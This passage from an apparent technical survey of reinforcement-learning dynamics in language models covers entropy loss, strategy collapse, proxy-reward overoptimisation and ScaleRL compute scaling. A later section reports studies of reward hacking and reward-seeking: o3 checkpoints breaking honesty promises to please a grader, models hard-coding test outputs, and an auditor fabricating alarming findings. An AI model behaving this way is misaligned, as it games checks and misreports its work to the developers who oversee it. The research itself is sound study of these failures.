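Later results weaken the case that losing entropy causes worse performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several RL methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61 and 71 per cent of MATH500 problems. Methods that kept more entropy did not consistently score higher. ScaleRL, covered in a later section, also found that entropy did not predict performance.

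Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, argue that entropy over the whole run matters more than its final value. Across checkpoints, accuracy rose with the total entropy accumulated so far. Part of this correlation is automatic, because later checkpoints have also had more training. The comparison between runs is better evidence. Algorithms that lost entropy early did much worse than those that kept it steady, while differences in entropy confined to the last few steps hardly mattered. The feedback loop would produce this pattern, because entropy helps a model improve only if it still has time to learn from the better answers it finds.

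### Does RL reduce the range of problems a model can solve?

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 5 per cent of the time. Its average pass@1 is 27.5 per cent and its average pass@64 is 98 per cent. RL then strengthens an approach that suits only the first problem, and the success rates become 95 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Average pass@1 rises to 48 per cent, but average pass@64 falls to 53 per cent.

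Critics say that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, while the model loses some rarer solutions. Petrenko and colleagues cite three studies in which pass@1 rose while pass@k fell. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) cites further work that reports the same tradeoff. The explanations it lists include that training on some problems interferes with others, and that training continues on problems the model has already mastered.

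Defenders of RL reply that pass@k exaggerates what the original model could do. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a pass@1024 of 64 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* therefore counts an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that, by this measure, RL does extend what models can solve.

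Cui and colleagues take a position in between. They accept that a model's performance has a ceiling once its entropy runs out, but attribute that ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to RL itself. Differences between RL methods support this. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, DAPO had the highest MATH500 accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter models, 77.2 per cent, when each model always chose the most probable token. Its pass@64 was 92.6 per cent, while a method with lower accuracy reached 94.8 per cent.

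Both sides can be right about different problems, because RL can make some rare solutions common and others rarer. The criticism is strongest where the model can't guess the answer and $k$ is small enough to be practical. A lower pass@1024 may not matter for a product that gives each user a single answer. It matters more for continued RL, which can only reinforce solutions that the model still samples.

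### From narrowing to lost performance

Narrowing alone doesn't lower the training reward, as the A-B-C example shows. For performance to fall, something must also make the favoured answer fail. A large or mistaken update could do this, and so could answers growing past the length limit. Since all prompts share the same weights, training on one prompt can also damage the answer to another.

The damage from a bad update depends on which alternatives remain. Suppose an update ruins answer A. If answer B still has a probability of 0.21, about 98 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain at least one B, and RL can shift probability to it. If B's probability has fallen to 0.001, only 1.6 per cent of groups contain one, and the run lacks a training signal, like the runs in the previous section.

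*Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter run that collapsed. The model solved 60.8 per cent of MATH500 problems at step 3,600 and 0.2 per cent at step 4,000, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Around the time of the collapse, the model had no differences in reward to learn from in most updates.

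### The theory of strategy collapse

Huang and colleagues argue that narrowing alone eventually causes collapse. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training updates strengthen or weaken together. On MATH-500, these groups matched recognisable solution methods fairly well. Under certain assumptions, they prove that GRPO, DAPO and GSPO each concentrate almost all of a prompt's probability on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy, and conclude that continued training must eventually push the model below this minimum.

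The conclusion doesn't clearly follow. Their minimum grows as $m N^{P}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies per problem at the start, $N$ the number of problems and $P$ the accuracy. For 500 problems with four strategies each and 70 per cent accuracy, that is about 310, ignoring constants. A model with only one working strategy per problem would still have 500. They also argue from how much entropy training can remove, but the A-B-C example shows that concentrating on one correct answer can be harmless. Huang and colleagues also make an exception for GPQA, where the four answer choices break one of their assumptions, so concentration need not cause collapse.

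Their experiments are more persuasive than the theory. On the 2026 AIME, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly under all five training recipes: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, GRPO with a KL divergence penalty, and GRPO with a penalty on Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. Both Qwen and Phi models showed this pattern.

They also propose a warning signal that measures how closely the gradients from a group of answers agree. For a group of 16 answers, it is about 1 if the gradients are unrelated and 16 if they are identical. In a GRPO run, the signal passed its alarm threshold of 1.013 long before accuracy fell, so it warned of the fall but gave little indication of when it would come.

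Mesh Learning, a proposed remedy, has another model suggest four solution methods for each training problem. It samples answers for each method and adds a penalty during training if some methods gain probability much faster than others. The suggestions alone barely helped. With the penalty, training remained stable and Qwen3-4B scored 56.7 per cent on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3 for the best other recipe. Its pass@128 exceeded the baselines' by up to 32.6 points. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B was smaller, from 10.0 to 13.3 per cent, or four more correct answers out of 120. These results suggest that keeping several methods available prevents some collapses, but they don't show that losing methods causes every collapse.

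### Rise and collapse in programming

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming, with a reward of 1 if the code passed its tests and 0 otherwise. In a single-seed REINFORCE run of 200 steps, the larger model's accuracy rose from 25 to 81 per cent in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end. The main experiments used ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps, each starting from an earlier campaign's weights. The table gives final accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

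| Training | Seeds | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25.0 |
| REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8 |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0 |

On average, every method left the model worse than it started. GRPO reduced this decline by carrying more of each campaign's progress into the next, but within a campaign, accuracy still ended about 17 points below its peak under both GRPO and REINFORCE. At 3 billion parameters, GRPO helped little: the model ended at 6.8 per cent, compared with 4.9 under REINFORCE.

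Some of that 17-point gap is probably noise, because chance inflates the highest of many scores. With 20 measurements per campaign and a standard deviation of 9 points, the average gap would be about 17 points even if the model never changed. Noise could also explain why the two algorithms had nearly the same gap. It can't explain why REINFORCE ended so far below the untrained model, or the fall to near zero in the 200-step run.

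With early stopping, each new campaign started from the previous campaign's best checkpoint and ended about three steps after the point where the previous one had peaked. This nearly doubled final accuracy with REINFORCE. With GRPO, it raised final accuracy by about 3 points in two of three seeds, but the third seed fell to zero after its tenth campaign, having been at 33 to 34 per cent after its eighth and ninth.

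Lin believes training first sharpened useful behaviour and then narrowed the model around brittle patterns. The main experiments measured only accuracy, so they can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as a training-inference mismatch.

### Which part of the loop each control changes

Developers can intervene at several points in the loop.

| Control | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the group's average reward | Stops an answer from gaining merely because the model sampled it |
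| Higher upper clipping limit | Lets rare good tokens gain more from each batch |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Restrain the updates that most sharpen existing preferences |
| Entropy bonus | Pushes probabilities towards equality |
| KL penalty | Pulls the model back towards a reference model |
| Dividing rewards by frequency | Removes the advantage of being common |
| Mesh Learning | Changes what the model samples and balances how fast methods grow |
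| Early stopping | Ends the loop without changing it |

The upper clipping limit mainly holds back rare tokens. With a limit of 1.2, a token's probability can grow to 1.2 times its old value before clipping applies, but a token that starts at 0.9 can't grow that much because probability can't exceed 1. DAPO raises this limit to 1.28. The lower limit stops penalised tokens from vanishing too quickly. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms both effects in mathematics training, where removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it.

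Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding can bias clipping in the opposite direction. Many training programs store log-probabilities in BF16, whose values near −5 are about 0.03 apart. They proved that the resulting ratios are slightly too high on average. They also measured more tokens reaching the upper limit and fewer reaching the lower one, which reduces entropy. By a rough calculation, the average error is about 0.01 per cent for log-probabilities near −5, so the theorem may not fully explain what they measured. Calculating the ratios in full precision avoids the problem.

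Cui and colleagues designed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov to act on the covariance in their formula. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a few tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an RL training library, reports average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO scored 45.8 per cent, GRPO with a higher upper limit 47.2, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2. At 7 billion parameters, the scores ranged only from 38.6 to 40.6. Clip-Cov does not prevent every collapse, since the run that fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent was using it.

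An entropy bonus is hard to tune. Applied Compute, an AI company, warns that entropy still falls if the bonus is too small and that the text becomes incoherent if it is too large. Suppose only one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 earns a reward of 1. With a bonus coefficient of 0.05, the best policy gives that token a probability of 99.98 per cent. With a coefficient of 0.1, the probability is only 18 per cent. Verma ran into both problems with a search agent, whose entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. Petrenko and colleagues instead adjust the strength of their entropy controls during training to hold entropy near a target.

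A KL penalty preserves the reference model's preferences, which may not be useful. In the A-B-C example with a small penalty, C almost disappears, and A and B end at about 0.625 and 0.375, the same ratio as at the start. The penalty preserves the starting ratio less well when one approach is slightly better than another. If two approaches are equally common in the reference model but succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time, a penalty of 0.1 gives a final ratio of 2.7 to 1, while a penalty of 0.01 gives 22,000 to 1. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that no fixed KL penalty can prevent concentration if the reward gap is large enough.

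The reference model can also be a bad one. Lin tested KL penalties over three consecutive 50-step campaigns, with one run per setting. In the first campaign, all the runs got close to perfect accuracy and then fell below 10 per cent by the end. The unpenalised run finished the next two campaigns at 75 and 22 per cent, while the penalised runs finished them at 10 per cent or less. Lin attributes this difference to the penalty tying each new campaign to the damaged model left by the previous one.

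## When reward rises while the intended performance falls

In many of the collapses described so far, the training reward fell along with the model's ability, so developers watching the reward could have noticed the problem. The reward can also keep rising while the model gets worse at what the developers want. A better optimisation algorithm doesn't fix this, because the fault is in the reward.

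Researchers use the term "proxy reward" for the score that training maximises, to distinguish it from the performance that developers intend. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

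### A reward model in place of human judges

Studying overoptimisation requires the true reward at many points in training, and human judgements are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

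The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy before RL. The change in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. A larger $\beta$ means that the proxy's errors catch up with the policy sooner.

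The slope of this curve is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. It reaches zero at

$$d^\star = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

where the score is $\beta d^\star$. The score returns to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always $e$, or about 2.7, times as far as the peak. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the peak comes at a distance of about 10.3 with a score of 3.1, and the whole gain is gone at a distance of about 28.

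In these experiments $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a model whose performance peaks at step 1,000 falls back to its pre-RL level by about step 2,700 and stays below it from then on.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. In the formula, reducing $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the example's peak from 10.3 to 54.6 and raises the score there from 3.1 to 10.9. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect. The size of the policy mattered less, and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one.

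The gold model is only a stand-in for human judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes choose answers that merely look good, and that the experiment leaves out this source of error.

### Why the true reward turns down

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Moving to answers that score one point higher on the proxy then raises the true score by

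$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{true score})}{\text{Var}(\text{true score}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points on average. If the variances are equal, every point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. The model improves less than the proxy suggests, but it never gets worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if the longer answer is better in every training pair, the proxy learns to favour length. RL then produces answers far longer than any in those pairs, and the proxy still scores them highly even though the extra length no longer helps. Testing the proxy on answers like those in its training data can't directly reveal this problem, although Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss were equally robust.

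### A search agent with five rewards

A verifiable reward, which is computed by a program, avoids the errors of a learned judge but can still reward the wrong thing. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text. The reward combined several terms. Its base was the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. It added points for answers that drew on the retrieved passages and subtracted points for tool calls, repeated queries and badly formed calls.

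At step 500 the model answered about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions exactly. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9 per cent. At step 1,302 the answers reached the length limit and the run collapsed. Doubling the limit delayed the collapse only until step 1,416.

Accuracy improved early in the run before it fell, so Verma's summary that the reward "climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell" is too simple. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Verma's small validation sets elsewhere in the project had about 36 questions per dataset. If this run used the same sets, covering six datasets, a drop of 7 points would be less than two standard errors.

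The explanation is still plausible. When the reward is a simple sum of its parts, a wrong answer still earns points for using the retrieved text. Suppose those points have a weight of 0.3, and the model raises its score for using the text from 0.2 to 0.9 while its F1 score falls by 0.07. The total reward rises by 0.14, although the answers are worse.

To remedy this, Verma multiplied the extra terms by $F\sigma(F)$, where $F$ is the F1 score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one, so a completely wrong answer gets no reward for style and no penalty for wasteful searching. In a later comparison, a run that used the simple sum without this factor performed worse but did not collapse.

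### Rewards for short answers

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on problems that need far fewer, so developers reward brevity. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO, using 16 answers per group. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. In three runs, wrong answers also lost points according to their length, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Before training, the model solved 88.8 per cent of MATH-500 problems and used an average of 5,553 tokens.

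| Weight of the penalty on wrong answers | Accuracy at step 400 (%) | At step 800 | At step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one seed | 88.6 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| None, another seed | 87.8 | 67.8 | 59.6 | 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 1,453 |

All three penalised runs collapsed, and so did one of the two without a penalty. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable, but these five runs are weak evidence for that. Even if the penalty had no effect, there would be a 40 per cent chance that the one surviving run was unpenalised. The run with the largest penalty was also the last to collapse. The paper does report a similar pattern across 11 reward designs.

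GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which helps explain why even a tiny penalty can matter. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers of different lengths. Their rewards differ only because of the penalty, and after the division their advantages are +1 and −1, whether the penalty's weight is 0.10 or 0.01. The brevity bonus has the same effect in groups where every answer is correct. All five runs used that bonus, and such groups were probably common because the model already solved most problems.

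The paper's explanation assumes that the penalty is largest for long wrong answers, but its printed formula deducts more points from short ones, which would encourage longer wrong answers. The bonus may therefore have done more damage than the penalty.

These collapses weren't overoptimisation in the strict sense either. Excluding a separate point for correct formatting, a model with 59.6 per cent accuracy can earn at most 0.775 per problem, even with the full bonus on every correct answer. The untrained model earned at least 0.888. Unless accuracy held up much better on the training problems, GRPO must also have lowered the average proxy reward it was supposed to raise, by magnifying small differences in length.

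### Models that grade themselves

Some methods use no reference answers. They treat the model's most common final answer to a problem as correct and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. *M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, SRT, on Qwen3-4B-Base. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | MATH500 | GPQA | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 | 29.9 | 0.8 |
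| SRT, best checkpoint | 79.2 | 35.0 | 12.5 |
| SRT, final checkpoint | 47.5 | 25.9 | 7.5 |

Using a majority vote as the reward helps at first because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single answer. But suppose the model solves one problem 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer when it fails on the second. Training pushes the first success rate towards 100 per cent and the second towards zero. The average reward rises from 0.6 towards 1, while average accuracy stays at 50 per cent. A model that answered "7" to every problem would also earn the full reward.

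That weakness probably doesn't fully explain SRT's decline. The training reward in these runs also eventually crashed, after entropy had dropped sharply early in training. Sampling more answers per problem slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

Bai and colleagues' method, M-GRPO, adds a second copy of the model whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. The slow copy supplies a quarter of the votes, and the method discards answers with unusually low entropy. The model trained with M-GRPO finished at 79.75 per cent on MATH500, slightly above SRT's best checkpoint. With 32 answers per problem, however, the slow copy's 8 votes can't outweigh 24 matching answers from the model being trained, and the slow copy gradually follows that model. A longer run is needed to find out whether M-GRPO prevents the collapse or only delays it.

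A voting reward depends on agreement about a problem, but the reward in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) does not. Zhong asked Qwen3.5-2B to give each of its own answers a reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Zhong trained 60 copies with GRPO for 600 steps each, on the same prompts in the same order but with different seeds. Some copies wrote that they had human-like feelings, one produced hyphenated nonsense, and another wrote that its own answer deserved full marks. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, but it shows how unreliable training can become when nothing outside the model determines the reward.

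### Does more RL make models seek reward?

RL might also teach a model to pursue the grader's approval. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model hacks its reward if it earns a high score through actions its developers did not intend, whether or not it has any concept of reward. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. For example, it might solve a programming task properly only because it expects a grader to catch any cheating.

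Such a model can do well in training and on held-out tests, but its behaviour would change if it believed that no grader was watching or that the grader's criteria differed from what its developers wanted.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what models believed about their grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the reverse. Both copies then did a programming task in which they had to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise to be honest. The more the two copies differed in behaviour, the more the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader.

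They applied this to checkpoints from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints also tended to side more with the grader over users or developers on style choices such as whether to use double quotes. When the researchers tested documents about conflicts that did not involve the grader, the effect changed comparatively little during RL. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that later checkpoints absorb any document better.

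A separate experiment compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one company's run, but weaker evidence that it usually does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. That was a course project, and the difference could come from the model, its training or the details of the replication. The result still counts against Meinke's view that models now generally converge on reward-seeking.

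*Physics of RL* also gives a theoretical reason to expect more reward-seeking from more varied RL. In its toy model, each answer comes either from reasoning about reward or from a skill specific to the task, and whichever earns more reward becomes more common. Reasoning about reward is useful in every environment, so learning it in one can carry over to the others. In simulations with enough different environments, reward-seeking became dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

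The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. Commenters on the post objected that honest skills such as arithmetic also carry over widely, and that the toy model ignores a disadvantage of reasoning about reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports that experiments across RL pipelines support it.

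### Supervised fine-tuning on flawed answers

SFT has no reward for a model to exploit, but the model learns to copy the faults in its reference answers. Suppose 10 per cent of the programming solutions in a dataset pass their tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. The other 90 per cent are honest attempts, and half of those work. A model that fits this data closely will hard-code 10 per cent of the time and properly solve 45 per cent of problems.

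Suppose developers then continue with RL and use the tests as the reward. Hard-coding always earns 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average. If the model doesn't get better at honest solutions, RL trains it to hard-code almost every time. The reward rises from 0.55 to almost 1, and the share of problems the model properly solves falls from 45 per cent to almost zero. SFT, by contrast, reproduces hard-coding only about as often as it occurs in the data.

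Using fixed data isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation, though. Direct alignment methods train on fixed pairs of answers and make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones. These win rates followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RL. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The ordinary SFT loss reaches its minimum once the model matches its data, but these methods can keep lowering their loss by widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities.

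SFT can also inherit a proxy's errors if a reward model selects its training answers. Gao and colleagues sampled $n$ answers at a time and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. The gold score again rose and then fell as $n$ grew, although the policy never changed. Fine-tuning on such answers would train a model to imitate the proxy's mistakes. The damage from one round is limited because selecting the best of $n$ answers gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or only 1.8 nats for $n = 16$, but repeated rounds can move the model further from its starting point.

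The promise experiment shows a less obvious risk. Fine-tuning on text, without any reward, instilled the false beliefs and separated the two copies of the late checkpoint by 78 points. RL had apparently made the model sensitive to its grader, and supervised training on false documents then changed its behavior.

### Early stopping, KL limits and better graders

Early stopping works well if developers can measure the performance they want, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, stopping at any distance between 7 and 14 keeps at least 94 per cent of the best possible gain. But developers can't tell from the proxy reward that the peak has passed. Bai and colleagues chose SRT's best checkpoint by its accuracy, which a developer without reference answers could not do.

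A KL penalty seems to have much the same effect as early stopping. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a penalised run scored no better than an unpenalised run stopped at the same distance. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The right limit on distance also depends on the proxy. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the peak moves from a distance of 10.3 to 4.5. Training to the old limit of 10.3 would then achieve only 38 per cent of the best gain.

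Better graders can raise the peak. One approach is to collect new human judgements during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance among $k$ successive reward models adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true score. In the example, at a distance of 10.3, using four models instead of one would raise the score from 3.1 to 7.4. This assumes that each new model is as good as the last and that the distances can be added together, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

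The form of the judgement also matters. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and find hidden behaviours. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning the findings looked or by whether the auditor had found a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

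They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this comparison was more robust. In the best version, half of the training used targets without a planted behaviour, to discourage false alarms. Audit quality rose steadily over three passes through the data and reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The realism of the conversations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward did not target it separately.

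Developers can also adjust the proxy reward according to the intended measure. Lee and colleagues propose a method that rewards brevity only in correct answers and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. It cut the length of answers to MATH-500 problems by 62 per cent while keeping accuracy close to the original model's. This is practical in mathematics, where a program can check accuracy throughout training with little computation.

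Better grading may not remove reward-seeking. If a grader's scores always matched the developers' judgement, a model that sought the grader's approval and a model that shared the developers' aims could earn the same reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that training then could not penalise reward-seeking, even if the two models would behave very differently without a grader.

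## How predictably performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

The strongest evidence that developers can rely on RL, despite the failures described so far, comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025). In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, they used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a training recipe with predictable results, and settled on one they called ScaleRL. In one ScaleRL run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the model kept improving along a curve they had fitted to the first half of the run.

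### The ScaleRL experiments

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, after SFT on reasoning traces. Each update normally used 48 problems with 16 answers each, and using more compute meant going through the same 52,000 or so problems more times. After every 100 updates, the researchers measured the pass rate, or average accuracy, on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. They fitted these measurements with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

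$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ units of compute, and $R_0$ is the initial pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Khatri and colleagues started with a baseline similar to GRPO without a KL penalty. They tried changes to it in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones. They then removed the components of the combined recipe one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, to check that each still helped.

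ScaleRL combines existing methods. Its loss, CISPO, is REINFORCE with a capped importance ratio, so tokens that PPO clipping would remove stay in the update. The sampling software receives new weights as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer, and is never more than eight updates behind. ScaleRL drops groups in which every answer scores the same, and stops using a problem once the model solves it at least 90 per cent of the time. If the model reasons for too long, the software inserts an instruction to stop and give a final answer.

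For the standard version of ScaleRL, the fitted midpoint was 2,542 GPU-hours, the exponent $B$ was 1.92 and the ceiling was 0.610. The table shows the formula's results with these values.

| GPU-hours | Multiple of the midpoint | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,271 | ½ | 21% |
| 2,542 | 1 | 50% |
| 5,084 | 2 | 79% |
| 10,168 | 4 | 93% |
| 20,336 | 8 | 98% |

Doubling compute around the midpoint adds 29 per cent of the total gain, but doubling it from four to eight times the midpoint adds less than 5 per cent.

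A recipe that looks worse in a short run can have the higher ceiling. Increasing the batch from 512 to 2,048 answers per update raised the ceiling from 0.605 to 0.645 but delayed the midpoint from 2,818 to 10,909 hours. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, the formula gives 0.56 for the smaller batch and 0.43 for the larger one after 8,000 hours. The larger batch takes the lead at about 34,000 hours.

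### How hard was the forecast?

For the 100,000-hour run, Khatri and colleagues used the larger batch and fitted the curve to the measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 hours. As training continued, later measurements stayed close to the curve. The same happened with Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and trained to 45,000.

However, the forecast was easier than it sounds. By the fitted formula, the 8-billion-parameter model had already made 93 per cent of its total gain at 50,000 hours and would have made 98 per cent at 100,000. The total gain can't exceed the ceiling of 0.645, so the predicted rise over the second half of the run was at most 3 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been nearly right. The second half mainly showed that the model didn't get worse with more training.

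The estimated ceiling still depended on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same 1,500 to 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered that ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 with or without those hours.

Three separate runs of the standard ScaleRL recipe had ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. Three runs are too few to estimate how often ScaleRL fails. Adding the seven runs with one component removed and the eight at larger scales or with other settings gives about 18 runs without a reported collapse. If they all had the same chance of collapsing, that chance was probably below 15 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval).

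### Recipes that became unstable

Many of the other recipes became unstable after far fewer GPU-hours. The table shows the approximate number for each recipe.

| Recipe | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,500 |
| Baseline with an upper clipping limit of 1.26 | 5,000 |
| Baseline with 32-bit precision in the output layer | 6,000 |
| Baseline with the CISPO loss | 7,000 |
| GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's | 6,000 |
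| ScaleRL | No failure by 100,000 |

The best warning sign of instability was the share of answers cut off by the length limit. When this share reached 10 to 15 per cent, training usually became unstable, and performance fell and didn't recover without intervention. In ScaleRL runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5 per cent for over 90 per cent of training. For Scout, it never exceeded 2 per cent.

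Khatri and colleagues suggest that truncation does harm by shrinking the batch, because unfinished answers are dropped, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Losing 15 per cent of 768 answers leaves about 650, and ScaleRL trained stably with only 512. Truncation may instead be a symptom of answers becoming uncontrollably long, as in some of the earlier collapses. In either case, it is a useful warning sign and takes almost no effort to measure.

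GSPO, which uses one importance ratio for each whole answer, reached about as high a performance ceiling as CISPO but was less reliable. Several GSPO runs suddenly got much worse midway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint stabilized the 8-billion-parameter model, but Scout became unstable again after repeated restarts. The researchers checked their software for bugs and found none.

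### What changes the ceiling

In the short runs, computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, presumably by reducing the mismatch between the sampling and training software. Raising the upper clipping limit of the DAPO loss increased the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. CISPO was much less sensitive to its cap, and values of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same results.

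These differences mostly disappeared in the full recipe. When Khatri and colleagues went back to lower precision or to the DAPO loss but kept the rest of ScaleRL, the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin. Instability may therefore partly explain the low ceilings in the short runs. When something goes wrong and slows a run's progress, the fitted curve levels off as it would if the run were approaching its limit. The precision fix still helped Scout, so leaving it out because the smaller model didn't need it would have been a mistake.

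Entropy was a poor predictor of performance. Runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at almost exactly the same rate per update, but the run with the larger batch did much better on separate benchmarks throughout. Runs with smaller batches also stopped improving on those benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. A smooth curve on problems like the training ones therefore does not guarantee steady improvement on other tasks.

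### A curve that cannot fall

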